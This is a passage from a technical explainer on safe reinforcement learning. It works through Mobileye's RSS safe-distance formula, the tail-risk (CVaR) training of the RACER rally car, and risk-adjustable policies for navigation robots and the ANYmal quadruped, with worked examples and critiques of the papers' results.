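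A planner that does not learn then turns the Desires into a path for the next second, made of ten points a tenth of a second apart. It looks for the path with the lowest cost, which measures departures from the Desires. If another vehicle is labelled "give way", for instance, the car should reach the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after that vehicle does. If the other vehicle arrives after 0.4 seconds and the car after 0.6, the car is 0.3 seconds too early and the cost is 0.3.

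The planner can trade these costs against each other, but it cannot violate its hard constraints. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. Even if the learned part outputs a reckless merge, the car follows only a path that meets the constraints. Control engineers use barrier functions for a similar purpose, to keep a machine within safe limits.

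If the constraints prevent accidents, the reward no longer needs the −r term. Returns then stay between −1 and 1, so their variance is at most 1, and 10,000 runs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.01. Learning then handles only matters where optimizing the average is suitable, such as comfort and which gap to take.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the scheme on a double merge, where two streams of traffic meet and some cars in each have to cross to the other side. The policy first imitated human drivers, and then two groups of simulated cars took turns learning for ten rounds. The software and data were proprietary, and they describe the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment. They give no accident counts and no comparison with a policy trained on a large penalty, so the paper doesn't measure how much safer the division makes a car.

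A path can also pass a one-second check when braking can no longer prevent a collision. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs almost four seconds to stop.

### The safe-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, the subject of the 2017 paper, closes that gap with rules about distance. It does not promise that a car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. The aim is that the car never causes one. The paper turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules:

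- Do not hit a car from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other drivers give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The rule about hitting a car from behind has the simplest mathematics. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and may accelerate by up to a in the meantime. It then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The minimum safe distance is

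d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. The formula only has to compare stopping distances because b is smaller than B, so the gap is at its smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s² (illustrative values, not Mobileye's). The rear car covers 15.25 m while it responds, accelerating to 31 m/s, and needs another 96.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 m. The safe distance is therefore 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 m, or just under two seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

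Once the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates a limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same-lane rules, independent of Mobileye's, in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

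The formula contains no accident probability and does not have to be learned from crashes. If its assumptions hold, the car will never hit the one in front.

### What the guarantee assumes

Small changes in the assumed numbers change the safe distance a good deal. All of these cases start from the same two cars at 30 m/s:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 55 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 66 m |
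| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 77 m |
| Rear car can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, as on a wet road | 79 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 111 m |

Suppose the rear car keeps the 55 m gap, which assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car accelerates during its response time and then brakes at the minimum of 5 m/s², both of which RSS permits, it hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 38 km/h. A car can therefore obey every rule and still crash if the car ahead brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case, but point out that guarding against braking of any strength would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

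In effect, the assumed braking limit also sets a crash tolerance. A designer who picks 8 m/s² accepts whatever share of emergencies involves harder braking, much as a designer who picks a penalty accepts a crash rate. Engineers can explain and inspect the limit more easily than a penalty of 270,000, but they still need data to find out how often real drivers exceed it. Later researchers have worked on this. One study, listed in the bibliography of *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, calibrates RSS for car-following with records of ordinary driving.

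The rules also permit some collisions that a collision penalty would count. In one of the 2017 paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS does not require the car to slow down in case she steps out, and does not hold it responsible if she does so when it is too close to stop.

The formula's larger assumption is that perception is accurate. The planner keeps its distance only from the vehicles and people that the sensors report, so a cyclist they miss gets no protection. The 2017 paper treats such errors separately and relies on redundancy, with at least two independent systems able to detect any object. If each system fails dangerously once in about 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each system's failure rate with a feasible amount of recorded driving, which the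 paper puts at around 100,000 hours.

But if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, such as heavy spray that affects both cameras and lidar, the joint failure rate rises to about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times the target rate. Measuring how often the systems fail together is also a rare-event problem. With RSS, the system can learn manoeuvres without having to account for the tiny probability of an accident, but part of that difficulty remains in learning perception, where a formula for braking distance does not help.

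### Mobileye's description in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still describes its system in these terms. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) presents RSS as "core safety principles that don't need to be learned" and claims that building in such structure reduces variance, which is the 2016 argument in brief. Mobileye (2026) calls RSS foundational to its vehicle safety architecture. Neither post compares accident rates with and without the rules. According to a May 2026 headline on Mobileye's *AV Safety* page, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified its safety approach for SAE Level 4, at which a car drives itself without human backup under set conditions.

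The learned part of Mobileye's system has grown considerably. The company now trains its driving policy by self-play, with simulated cars, pedestrians and buses that interact on its maps. Schwiger reports that the system has a fast layer that controls steering and braking dozens of times a second and handles immediate safety, and a slower layer that interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer blocking a lane. The slow layer can make the car more cautious or more willing to yield, but it does not steer or brake. Mobileye has also adopted one of the replies to its own argument, using a program called Meteor to search for rare situations that the system handles badly and another called Genario to generate synthetic training scenarios from them.

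Other companies combine the two approaches more openly. GM's *Compound AI* describes training that can penalise collisions and boundary violations, followed by guardrails that act directly on the planned path to enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins.

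## A rally car trained on its worst predicted outcomes

Mobileye's safe-distance rules work because engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance on a flat road. Nobody has an equally good formula for when a light car sliding across bumpy ground will roll over. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) instead used a tail-risk objective to train a one-tenth-scale rally car to drive off-road by trial and error. They counted high-speed collisions and rollovers as failures.

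The car was trained outdoors as well as in simulation, so avoiding crashes mattered as much during training as afterwards. A crash can damage the car, and somebody may have to put it back on its wheels. The fastest policy drives close to the speeds at which the car rolls over, so a policy that is still learning how fast it can drive will sometimes go too fast.

In RACER, a distributional critic predicts the returns that could follow an action, and a policy network, the actor, learns to maximise the CVaR of that prediction. RACER trains several critics separately, so disagreement between their predictions shows where data is scarce. The car starts with a low speed limit, which rises as the critics' predictions converge.

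### From predicted returns to CVaR

At each step, the policy receives the car's velocity, motion-sensor readings and the directions to the next two GPS checkpoints. It outputs a steering command and a target speed. The reward is the part of the car's velocity that points towards the next checkpoint.

The critic is categorical, meaning it divides possible returns into bins and assigns each bin a probability. This lets it predict a tall peak for normal driving and a small, separate peak for a rollover. The Gaussian critics in some earlier methods cannot represent this shape.

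Suppose the bins are 25 points apart, the car receives a reward of 3, and the critic predicts a return of exactly 50 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the target for the current state is 3 + 0.99 × 50 = 52.5. That is a tenth of the way from 50 to 75, so the algorithm assigns 90% of the probability to the 50 bin and 10% to the 75 bin, then adjusts the critic towards this distribution. Over many updates, the critic learns to predict a rollover from the states that lead up to it. The algorithm reuses each stored step many times, which makes training on a real car practical.

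Stachowicz and Levine used q = 0.1 for most of their results. To calculate CVaR, the algorithm adds up the probabilities from the worst bin upwards, caps the running total at q, divides by q, and takes the differences between neighbouring bins. Those differences are the weights in the average:

| Return | Probability | Running total | Capped at 0.1, then divided by 0.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
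| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

In this invented example, CVaR is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 25, while the mean is 81.

The last step of the algorithm printed in the paper appears to contain a misprint. It takes differences of the original running total instead of the capped one, which gives back the original probabilities, so the result is just the mean, 81. Anyone who copied the printed steps would train an ordinary policy without noticing. The surrounding text describes the calculation correctly.

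The actor then changes its steering and speed in whichever direction raises CVaR. Applying CVaR at every step is an approximation, because CVaR is inconsistent over time. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that a common version of this procedure may not optimise either of the two standard forms of CVaR.

### What one pessimistic critic changes

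RACER trains several critics independently and pools their predictions with equal weight to capture epistemic uncertainty. Training makes the critics agree only on driving the car has already done, so Stachowicz and Levine expect the critics to disagree elsewhere.

Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 100 for certain, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a rollover, with a return of 0, and a 50% chance of a return of 100. In the pooled distribution, the rollover has a probability of 10%. The mean is 90, but at q = 0.1 the worst tenth consists entirely of rollovers, so CVaR is 0. If the algorithm calculated each critic's CVaR separately and averaged them, the result would be 80, because four of the five values would be 100.

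The paper's first theorem says that this holds in general. The CVaR of the pooled distribution is never higher than the average of the critics' own CVaRs:

CVaR(pooled) ≤ (1/N) × [CVaR(critic 1) + … + CVaR(critic N)].

The inequality is correct, but the printed proof wrongly treats the pooled distribution as a weighted sum of random variables. Taking the worst tenth of each critic's predictions gives one possible tenth of the pool, and its average is the right-hand side of the inequality. CVaR is the average of the worst tenth of the whole pool, regardless of which critics made those predictions, so it can't be higher.

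A second theorem limits the gap between the two sides to at most the average distance between each critic's tail and the pooled tail, where distance means how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. In the example, four critics have tails at 100, while the fifth critic's tail and the pooled tail are at 0. The average distance is therefore 80, which equals the gap. In tests on randomly generated mixtures, Stachowicz and Levine found that the gap and the distance rose and fell together.

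They also give a case where disagreement between critics does not lower the pooled CVaR below the average of the critics' own CVaRs. In this case q = 0.5, and one critic predicts 100 or 50 with equal probability, while the other predicts 100 or −50 with equal probability. Their own CVaRs are 50 and −50, which average 0. The worst half of the pool contains 50 and −50 in equal parts, so its CVaR is also 0.

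The discussion so far does not distinguish a tail-risk objective from a larger penalty. In the example with five critics, multiplying the rollover loss by ten would also have lowered the mean to 0, as the two-outcome formula predicts. The two approaches differ when the car considers a speed it has never tried. Suppose the critics predict returns of 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 for that speed, each with certainty, and all predict 95 for a familiar speed. The untried speed has the higher mean, 100, because the high predictions offset the low ones. At q = 0.1, however, its CVaR is 60, so the familiar speed scores better, at 95. A collision penalty would not change the mean here, since no critic predicts a collision. Stachowicz and Levine make the same distinction. A larger penalty can make a policy cautious about known randomness, but making it cautious about missing data requires a risk measure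 on a distribution that includes the critics' uncertainty.

CVaR does not supply that uncertainty by itself, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows with a simulated choice between two routes. A vehicle taking the short route crosses three hazardous cells and crashes on about 27% of drives, but the route has a better mean outcome than the detour. The planner learns from a fixed dataset with few visits to those cells. When it maximised the mean under a single model fitted to the data, it always took the short route. When it applied CVaR to the same model, it took the short route as long as the data on the hazards was thin. It chose the detour regardless of the amount of hazard data only when it applied CVaR to a credal set, a range of probability models that could each be true given the data.

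A small dataset can contain no crashes by chance, which would explain this result. If each hazardous cell had a 10% crash probability, or 27% for the whole route, a dataset with five visits to each cell would have about a one in five chance of containing no crashes. A model fitted to the crash frequencies in that dataset would estimate the probability as zero, and no penalty or value of q would change that estimate.

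Some later driving research uses the same components but measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) averages the critics' separate CVaRs and uses their standard deviation as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the five critics above, one of which predicts a rollover, this gives an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 40. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses the total uncertainty to adjust a slack term, which in control usually means the amount by which a constraint may be violated. RACER's pooling is simpler, but as *BCPPO* (2026) observes, it exposes the actor to both kinds of uncertainty at once. A low CVaR could then mean either a known danger, which an engineer would want to avoid, or a lack of data,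 which an engineer would want to investigate cautiously.

### A speed limit that rises with experience

Even a pessimistic policy has to start somewhere, and at the start its critics have learned nothing. RACER therefore begins with a low maximum speed. The limit is soft. If v⁻ and v⁺ are the lowest and highest permitted speeds, μ is their midpoint and η is half the distance between them, the car's target speed is

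η × tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ,

where a is the speed that the actor outputs. With limits of 0 and 2 m/s, an output of 1.5 becomes 1.46, and an output of 4 becomes 1.99. If the upper limit rises to 4 m/s, the 1.5 becomes 1.51 and the 4 becomes 3.52. Raising the limit thus hardly changes slow driving that the car has already practised.

The algorithm moves the speed limit v⁺ in whichever direction raises CVaR. The printed formula has an extra minus sign and would do the opposite. Faster driving earns more reward, which pushes the limit up. At speeds beyond those in the data, however, the critics' predictions should spread out and lower CVaR, which holds the limit down. As the car drives near the current limit, the critics get data at those speeds, their predictions converge, and the limit can rise again.

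This depends on the critics' predictions differing where they have no data, but they might all be wrong in the same way. If faster driving has earned more reward at every speed so far, all the critics could predict that the trend continues, and the limit would rise without any evidence that the higher speed is safe.

Stachowicz and Levine guard against this by adding a second term to the critics' training, which narrows the predicted distribution for actions within the limits and widens it for actions the actor would take without them. A wide prediction has a low CVaR. If a critic spread its probability evenly over the five bins in the table, the mean would be 50 but CVaR at q = 0.1 would be 0. So the car treats speeds above the limit as risky partly because the added term widens the critics' predictions for them.

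Pessimism can also slow learning, since a policy that avoids everything uncertain gathers no data on which parts are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes exploring on optimistic estimates instead, within a CVaR constraint on cost. On one simulated navigation task with q = 0.25, the optimistic method earned less reward than a standard one when each used two cost critics (9.8 against 11.8), but it did better with larger ensembles. Each setting had only four training runs, so the differences are uncertain, but ensemble size evidently can affect the result.

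### A rollover costs the reward that would have followed

In RACER's simulated driving tasks, a rollover ends the run with zero reward rather than a large negative one. Returns in the bad tail of the distribution are low because the car misses the reward it would have earned if it had stayed upright.

If γ = 0.99 and a car earns a reward equal to its speed at every step, its return is 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600 if it keeps driving at 6 m/s and 300 at 3 m/s. An immediate rollover reduces either return to 0, so the loss doubles when the speed doubles. The effective penalty therefore grows as the policy improves, without anyone having to set a schedule, which is roughly what Knox and colleagues wanted from a collision penalty.

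The same arithmetic shows how lenient this is. Suppose driving at 4 m/s never causes a rollover, while speeding up to 6 m/s causes an immediate rollover with probability p and none afterwards. Under ordinary training, the faster option scores better as long as p is below one in three. At q = 0.1, p has to be below one in 30. The reward would also fail the audit's parked-car test, because a car that drives for a while and then rolls over keeps what it had earned and so scores higher than a parked car, which earns 0. This reward makes sense for a small rally car, which has to move to be useful, but it would be wrong for a vehicle with passengers, because the severity of injuries doesn't affect the return.

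In racing, a crash mostly means lost time, so adding a penalty for crashing may bring little benefit. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) tested adding a collision penalty to its normal reward. Over ten laps, the penalty increased lap times by up to 2.84% and their variance by 84%.

If the bad tail comes from runs that end early, tail-sensitive training should help less in tasks where runs cannot end early. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with a technique that does not use CVaR. Before each update, their algorithm looks for a slightly altered policy that performs worse than the current one. It calculates the direction of improvement at that policy, then updates the current one in that direction.

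The alteration strengthens the correction for rare bad actions. In a simplified case, the policy draws actions from a Gaussian distribution and the alteration shifts its mean by 0.1 standard deviations. Under the paper's formula, the correction for a bad action three standard deviations from the mean is about 30% stronger than usual, while the reinforcement for a good action equally far out is about 24% weaker. Actions within one standard deviation are almost unaffected.

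Mani and colleagues compared their method with standard training on three simulated robots. For the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d, a fall ends the trial but carries no penalty. Their method reduced falls and sped up learning on both. It helped little on HalfCheetah, a running robot whose trials continue however it moves. Mani and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's return distribution, which has no pronounced lower tail.

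Stachowicz and Levine tested the same cheetah with an added rule that ends the run if it fails to stay upright. RACER had 11 failures during training, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that doesn't weight the tail, had 152. RACER's final policy was also faster, at 9.61 against 7.67. This is only suggestive because the two papers use different methods, but it fits the explanation that these methods need a failure that cuts off future reward.

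Designers of tail-risk objectives still have to decide what ends a run. If the simulation continues after a collision and the car slows only briefly, the worst tenth of runs may contain slow laps and hardly any collisions.

### Two failures against four

On the real car, Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with *FastRLAP*, an earlier SAC-based system by Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues (2023) that also trains a one-tenth-scale car outdoors. Both learned to drive a figure-eight course, and their learning curves cover up to about 20 minutes.

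| | Failures in training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-based system | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER's final speed was 14% higher, with half as many failures. (The paper's introduction says "more than half", which doesn't match its own table.)

These numbers are tiny, and the paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error. If both systems were equally prone to failure, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time, and neither of the two fast failures a quarter of the time. The result shows that the method can run on a real car, but it is weak evidence that the method prevents crashes.

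The comparison also changes several things at once, and Stachowicz and Levine did not test them separately on the real car. RACER has a rising speed limit as well as a tail-risk objective. They explain that its early failures happened at low speed because the car began with a cautious limit. A simple schedule for raising the limit might also have kept early failures at low speed.

### Rollovers in simulation

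The simulated evidence is much stronger. Stachowicz and Levine trained each method five times, for 250,000 steps each, on an endless flat plain and on randomly generated bumpy ground. The car drove towards random goals, and each rollover counted as a failure. The table gives averages over the five runs:

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
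| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with an expected-cost constraint | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

RACER had about a quarter as many rollovers as SAC on both surfaces. On flat ground, its count varied by only about 4 between training runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

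Removing either the treatment of epistemic uncertainty or the rising limit increased rollovers by more than half. Without the limit, most of the extra rollovers on flat ground came early in training, as one would expect if the limit protects a policy that has had little training. The limit did not make the final policy faster. Stachowicz and Levine write that removing the treatment of epistemic uncertainty also lowers the final speed, but their figures support this only on flat ground.

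Neither removal took RACER back to the level of SAC. The remaining reduction could come from CVaR, the distributional critic, or whichever of the other two parts was still in place. Varying q helps to separate these causes. The policy was slower at q = 1 than at q = 0.1 and had far more rollovers. Weighting the worst outcomes therefore appears to help, even for a designer who only wants speed.

The reason they suggest is that a few rollovers with very low returns can distort the mean that an ordinary critic learns by minimising squared error. With fewer rollovers in the data, the critic can estimate normal driving more accurately. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

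The individual critics' predictions support the idea that pessimism about missing data contributes. In one sequence that ended in a rollover, only one critic predicted the danger, so the pooled mean stayed high while CVaR dropped sharply. In another, the car began to tip, the critics predicted a possible rollover, and the policy recovered by steering downhill, in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do. These are selected examples, so they show how the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

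The comparison with the constrained method does not show that constraints fail in general. Researchers usually apply an expected-cost constraint to the trained policy, whereas the table counts every rollover on the way there. The result also depends on what failure rate the designers permit. The safety critic, which estimates whether an action will remain safe and rejects risky ones, was at a disadvantage too. Its inventors trained it with unsafe data collected beforehand, and here there was none. On the cheetah task, a planning method that learned a model of the robot's movements had only 1 failure, compared with RACER's 11. (The paper prints exactly the same speed and margin of error for both, which may be a copying error.)

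RACER became much slower at q = 0.05 and below. A likely cause is that, with five critics, the worst 5% of their pooled predictions may all come from the most pessimistic critic, so the policy would be responding to that critic's mistakes. This limits how cautious designers can make the policy by lowering q. In the audit, the intersection reward needed a q of about 0.00004 to match even a drunk teenage driver. The tasks and rewards are different, but RACER had already slowed sharply at a q more than a thousand times as large.

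The ensemble also doesn't solve Mobileye's problem with rare accidents. RACER still rolled over about once every 3,600 steps during 250,000 steps on flat ground, which provided plenty of examples. Epistemic uncertainty can make a car avoid unfamiliar situations before it has any accidents there, which is an advantage over a penalty. But if a familiar manoeuvre fails once in a million attempts, the critics may all predict that it is safe after 10,000 attempts without a failure, and the CVaR estimate then won't reflect the risk.

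### How much depends on slow driving being safe

The rising limit assumes that people know in advance which actions are cautious, which for the rally car means driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine list this assumption among the method's limitations, and note that many robots, though not all, have a safe option, which is often to do nothing. A car that joins a motorway at 30 km/h is in danger because it is slow. A drone falls if it stops its propellers in mid-air, and a two-legged robot may fall over if it halts mid-step. For such machines, designers would have to find another measure of caution, which may change from one situation to the next.

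RACER therefore replaces fewer hand-written rules than you might expect from its objective. Its designers chose to limit speed, picked the starting speed, defined failure, placed the checkpoints and set q. The upper speed limit is also an explicit constraint on actions, although an algorithm adjusts it. This limit gives much less assurance than Mobileye's safe distance, because it is only as reliable as the critics' predictions at speeds just above those the car has tried.

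*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) more strictly separates learned speed control from the speed limit on an off-road vehicle. The vehicle learns how uncertain its movements are on different terrain and adapts its speed accordingly, but a separate speed limiter stays in place. The limit is based on how reliably the sensors can tell that unknown ground is clear, and the vehicle often reached it on open trails. The system does not penalise uncertainty itself. In one test, the vehicle slid through mud at high throttle with very uncertain movements, because its planner penalised hitting obstacles and it did not hit any. In RACER, CVaR would fall if the critics' predictions for such a slide differed, whether or not there was anything to hit.

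Stachowicz and Levine aim to reduce failures enough to get the best final performance. They say a full-scale self-driving car would need a true "safety constraint", which their method is not meant to provide. They expect that eliminating failures would take further knowledge of the particular machine and task.

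## Robots whose caution can be adjusted

RACER needed a newly trained policy for each value of q, but the right amount of caution depends on where a robot is. According to *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation*, a 2021 post by the South Korean laboratory NAVER LABS, a robot among small children should be very careful, while one in a part of a warehouse that only robots enter can hurry. The laboratory used a risk-conditioned policy, which takes the level of caution as an input alongside sensor readings, so an operator can change the robot's caution without retraining the policy.

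Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, describe how the laboratory trained this policy for a wheeled robot. At the start of each simulated run, the algorithm drew a value of q between 0 and 1 and gave it to both the policy and the distributional critic. In the better of two versions, it also drew a new q whenever it reused a stored step. The robot had to follow waypoints past obstacles, with a reward of −10 for a collision. Choi and colleagues tested it on 500 new runs with each of two sensor layouts, one that saw only ahead and one that saw a few directions all round:

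| Method | Collisions per run, forward view | Collisions per run, sparse all-round view |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable policy, q = 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Adjustable policy, q = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Adjustable policy, q = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Adjustable policy, q = 1 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| SAC | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| SAC-based policy, collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 0.81 |

Collisions mostly fell as q fell, so the setting works. But even at q = 1, where the adjustable policy maximises the ordinary mean, it had far fewer collisions than SAC. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the distributional critic or from training at many settings, rather than from extra weight on bad outcomes.

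Choi and colleagues suggest that risk measures can work better than a larger collision penalty, but their test favored the risk measures. In the two-outcome case, q = 0.25 multiplies the loss from a failure by four, while the largest penalty they tried was only double the normal one.

On a real robot in a cluttered office, SAC had five collisions over two runs of 53.7 metres. The adjustable policy had none at q = 0.25 and one at q = 0.75. A policy trained only for q = 0.25 also had none, but it wavered from side to side near obstacles and so took 141 and 128 seconds, compared with 107 and 114 for the adjustable one. NAVER LABS still called the simulated collision rates "disappointing" and partly blamed the sparse, cheap sensors.

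### From a quantile critic to a cautious step

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave the four-legged robot ANYmal a similar setting. The policy receives the robot's joint positions and velocities, a map of nearby ground heights, the speed the operator commands, and a number β that sets how cautious it is. During training, they drew a new β with each command.

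The critic is a quantile critic, which predicts N returns ordered from worst to best, each with a fixed probability of 1/N. RACER's critic instead assigned probabilities to a fixed set of returns.

A risk measure then turns these N returns into one value by weighting them unequally. Schneider and colleagues preferred the Wang measure, which comes from the pricing of insurance. Let τ be a share of outcomes, counted from the worst. The Wang measure gives that share a total weight of

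g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The weight of the k-th return is g(k/N) − g((k − 1)/N). At β = 0 all returns have equal weight and the value is the mean. A positive β moves weight towards the bad outcomes, and a negative β moves it towards the good ones, which makes the robot seek risk.

Suppose the robot stands in front of a high step, and the critic predicts five equally likely returns for trying to climb it:

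| Predicted return | Weight, mean (β = 0) | Weight, Wang, β = 1 | Weight, Wang, β = −1 | Weight, CVaR, q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.209 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.563 | 0 |
| **Value of climbing** | 66 | 32 | 89 | 30 |

If standing still always returns 60, climbing scores higher than standing still at β = −1 and β = 0, but lower at β = 1.

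The algorithm uses these values to compute advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. For a single step, the difference is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where r is the reward and V is the risk-weighted value. The advantage adds up these differences over the following steps, with later ones counting less, and the algorithm makes actions with positive advantages more likely. If we ignore rewards and discounting, moving from safe ground worth 60 into the attempt has an advantage of +6 at β = 0, +29 at β = −1 and −28 at β = 1. The same movement therefore becomes more likely at two settings and less likely at the third. Because the policy sees β, it can learn all three responses.

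### Why the Wang measure trained better than CVaR

In simulation, the CVaR version earned the lowest return of the variants Schneider and colleagues tried. They suggest that training is less stable because CVaR ignores part of the distribution (the three zeros in the table). They trained each variant only once, so the ranking could partly be luck. But Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, had similar trouble when they applied the method to a simulated robot with an arm. They could not train the CVaR version to pick up a cube, although the Wang version learned to. The CVaR version did learn a navigation task, but its performance collapsed when q was below 0.05.

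The Wang measure also reflects improvement when failures are so common that CVaR does not. If the delivery robot halves its crash rate from 30% to 15%, its CVaR at q = 0.1 stays at 0, but its value under the Wang measure with β = 1 rises from 32 to 51.

Rare failures also receive more weight. At β = 1.5, a 1% failure probability is multiplied by 20, and a probability of one in a million by about 570, whereas CVaR never multiplies a probability by more than 1/q. However, the extra weight only matters if the critic's predictions reflect the failure. The critic that Groom and colleagues used predicts 200 returns, and even with perfect training the lowest is at the 0.25th percentile of the distribution. A failure with a probability below one in 400 from a given state might therefore not change any of the 200 predictions.

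Schneider and colleagues also tried to make caution adjustable by changing only the reward. One version multiplied the reward for following the commanded speed by a number between 0 and 2, on the theory that lowering this reward would make the robot prioritize staying upright. With the multiplier at 0, the robot learned to stop walking. Their method earned more reward than this version and a second one that reweighted all the reward terms.

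### Forty-five attempts at a step

Schneider and colleagues then commanded the real ANYmal to walk up steps of 27 cm and 41 cm at 1.2 metres per second. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot got up the step and a failure if it didn't, whether or not it fell. If the robot didn't try, they counted a refusal.

| Step | Setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 (25%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
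| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 (12.5%) | 6 (75%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 (37.5%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 (85.7%) | 1 (14.3%) | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |

(The paper gives only percentages. They imply eight trials per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, the reverse of what its text says. The paper's table also gives the cautious setting as β = −1.5, although by its own definition caution means a positive β.)

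On the 41 cm step, the cautious setting prevented nearly all the failures by keeping the robot where it was. Refusing was right because no setting could get the robot up that step. If all three settings were equally likely to produce refusals, the chance that all six refusals would come from the cautious one would be about one in 8,000. Training produced something close to a rule about step height, although nobody wrote one.

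On the 27 cm step, which the robot could climb, an operator who turned up the caution to avoid failures would have gained nothing. With the cautious setting, the robot refused the step twice and failed on four of its six attempts. With the risk-seeking setting, it failed on three of eight. There were too few trials to show that caution makes climbing worse, but it might, because the cautious policy walked more slowly in simulation and a high step may need momentum.

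In one of the simulated tests, caution made the robot better at walking down steep stairs with 25 cm steps. At the cautious setting, its gait was slower and steadier and it got down safely on every attempt, while at the risk-seeking setting it usually fell. But the cautious setting also made the robot refuse to cross a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. At the risk-seeking setting it would attempt both, though it often crashed in the pit.

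A refusal is useful only if standing still is safe and someone notices. The real robot often stood in front of the step without responding to its forward command. An operator can walk it around the obstacle, but a robot delivering medicine alone would need a way to find another route or call for help. The learned limit is also less predictable than a written one. A rule against steps above 35 cm would have stopped all seven attempts on the higher step and none on the lower. The cautious policy instead tried one step that it could not climb and refused one that it sometimes could.

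### Separate policies for a smaller robot

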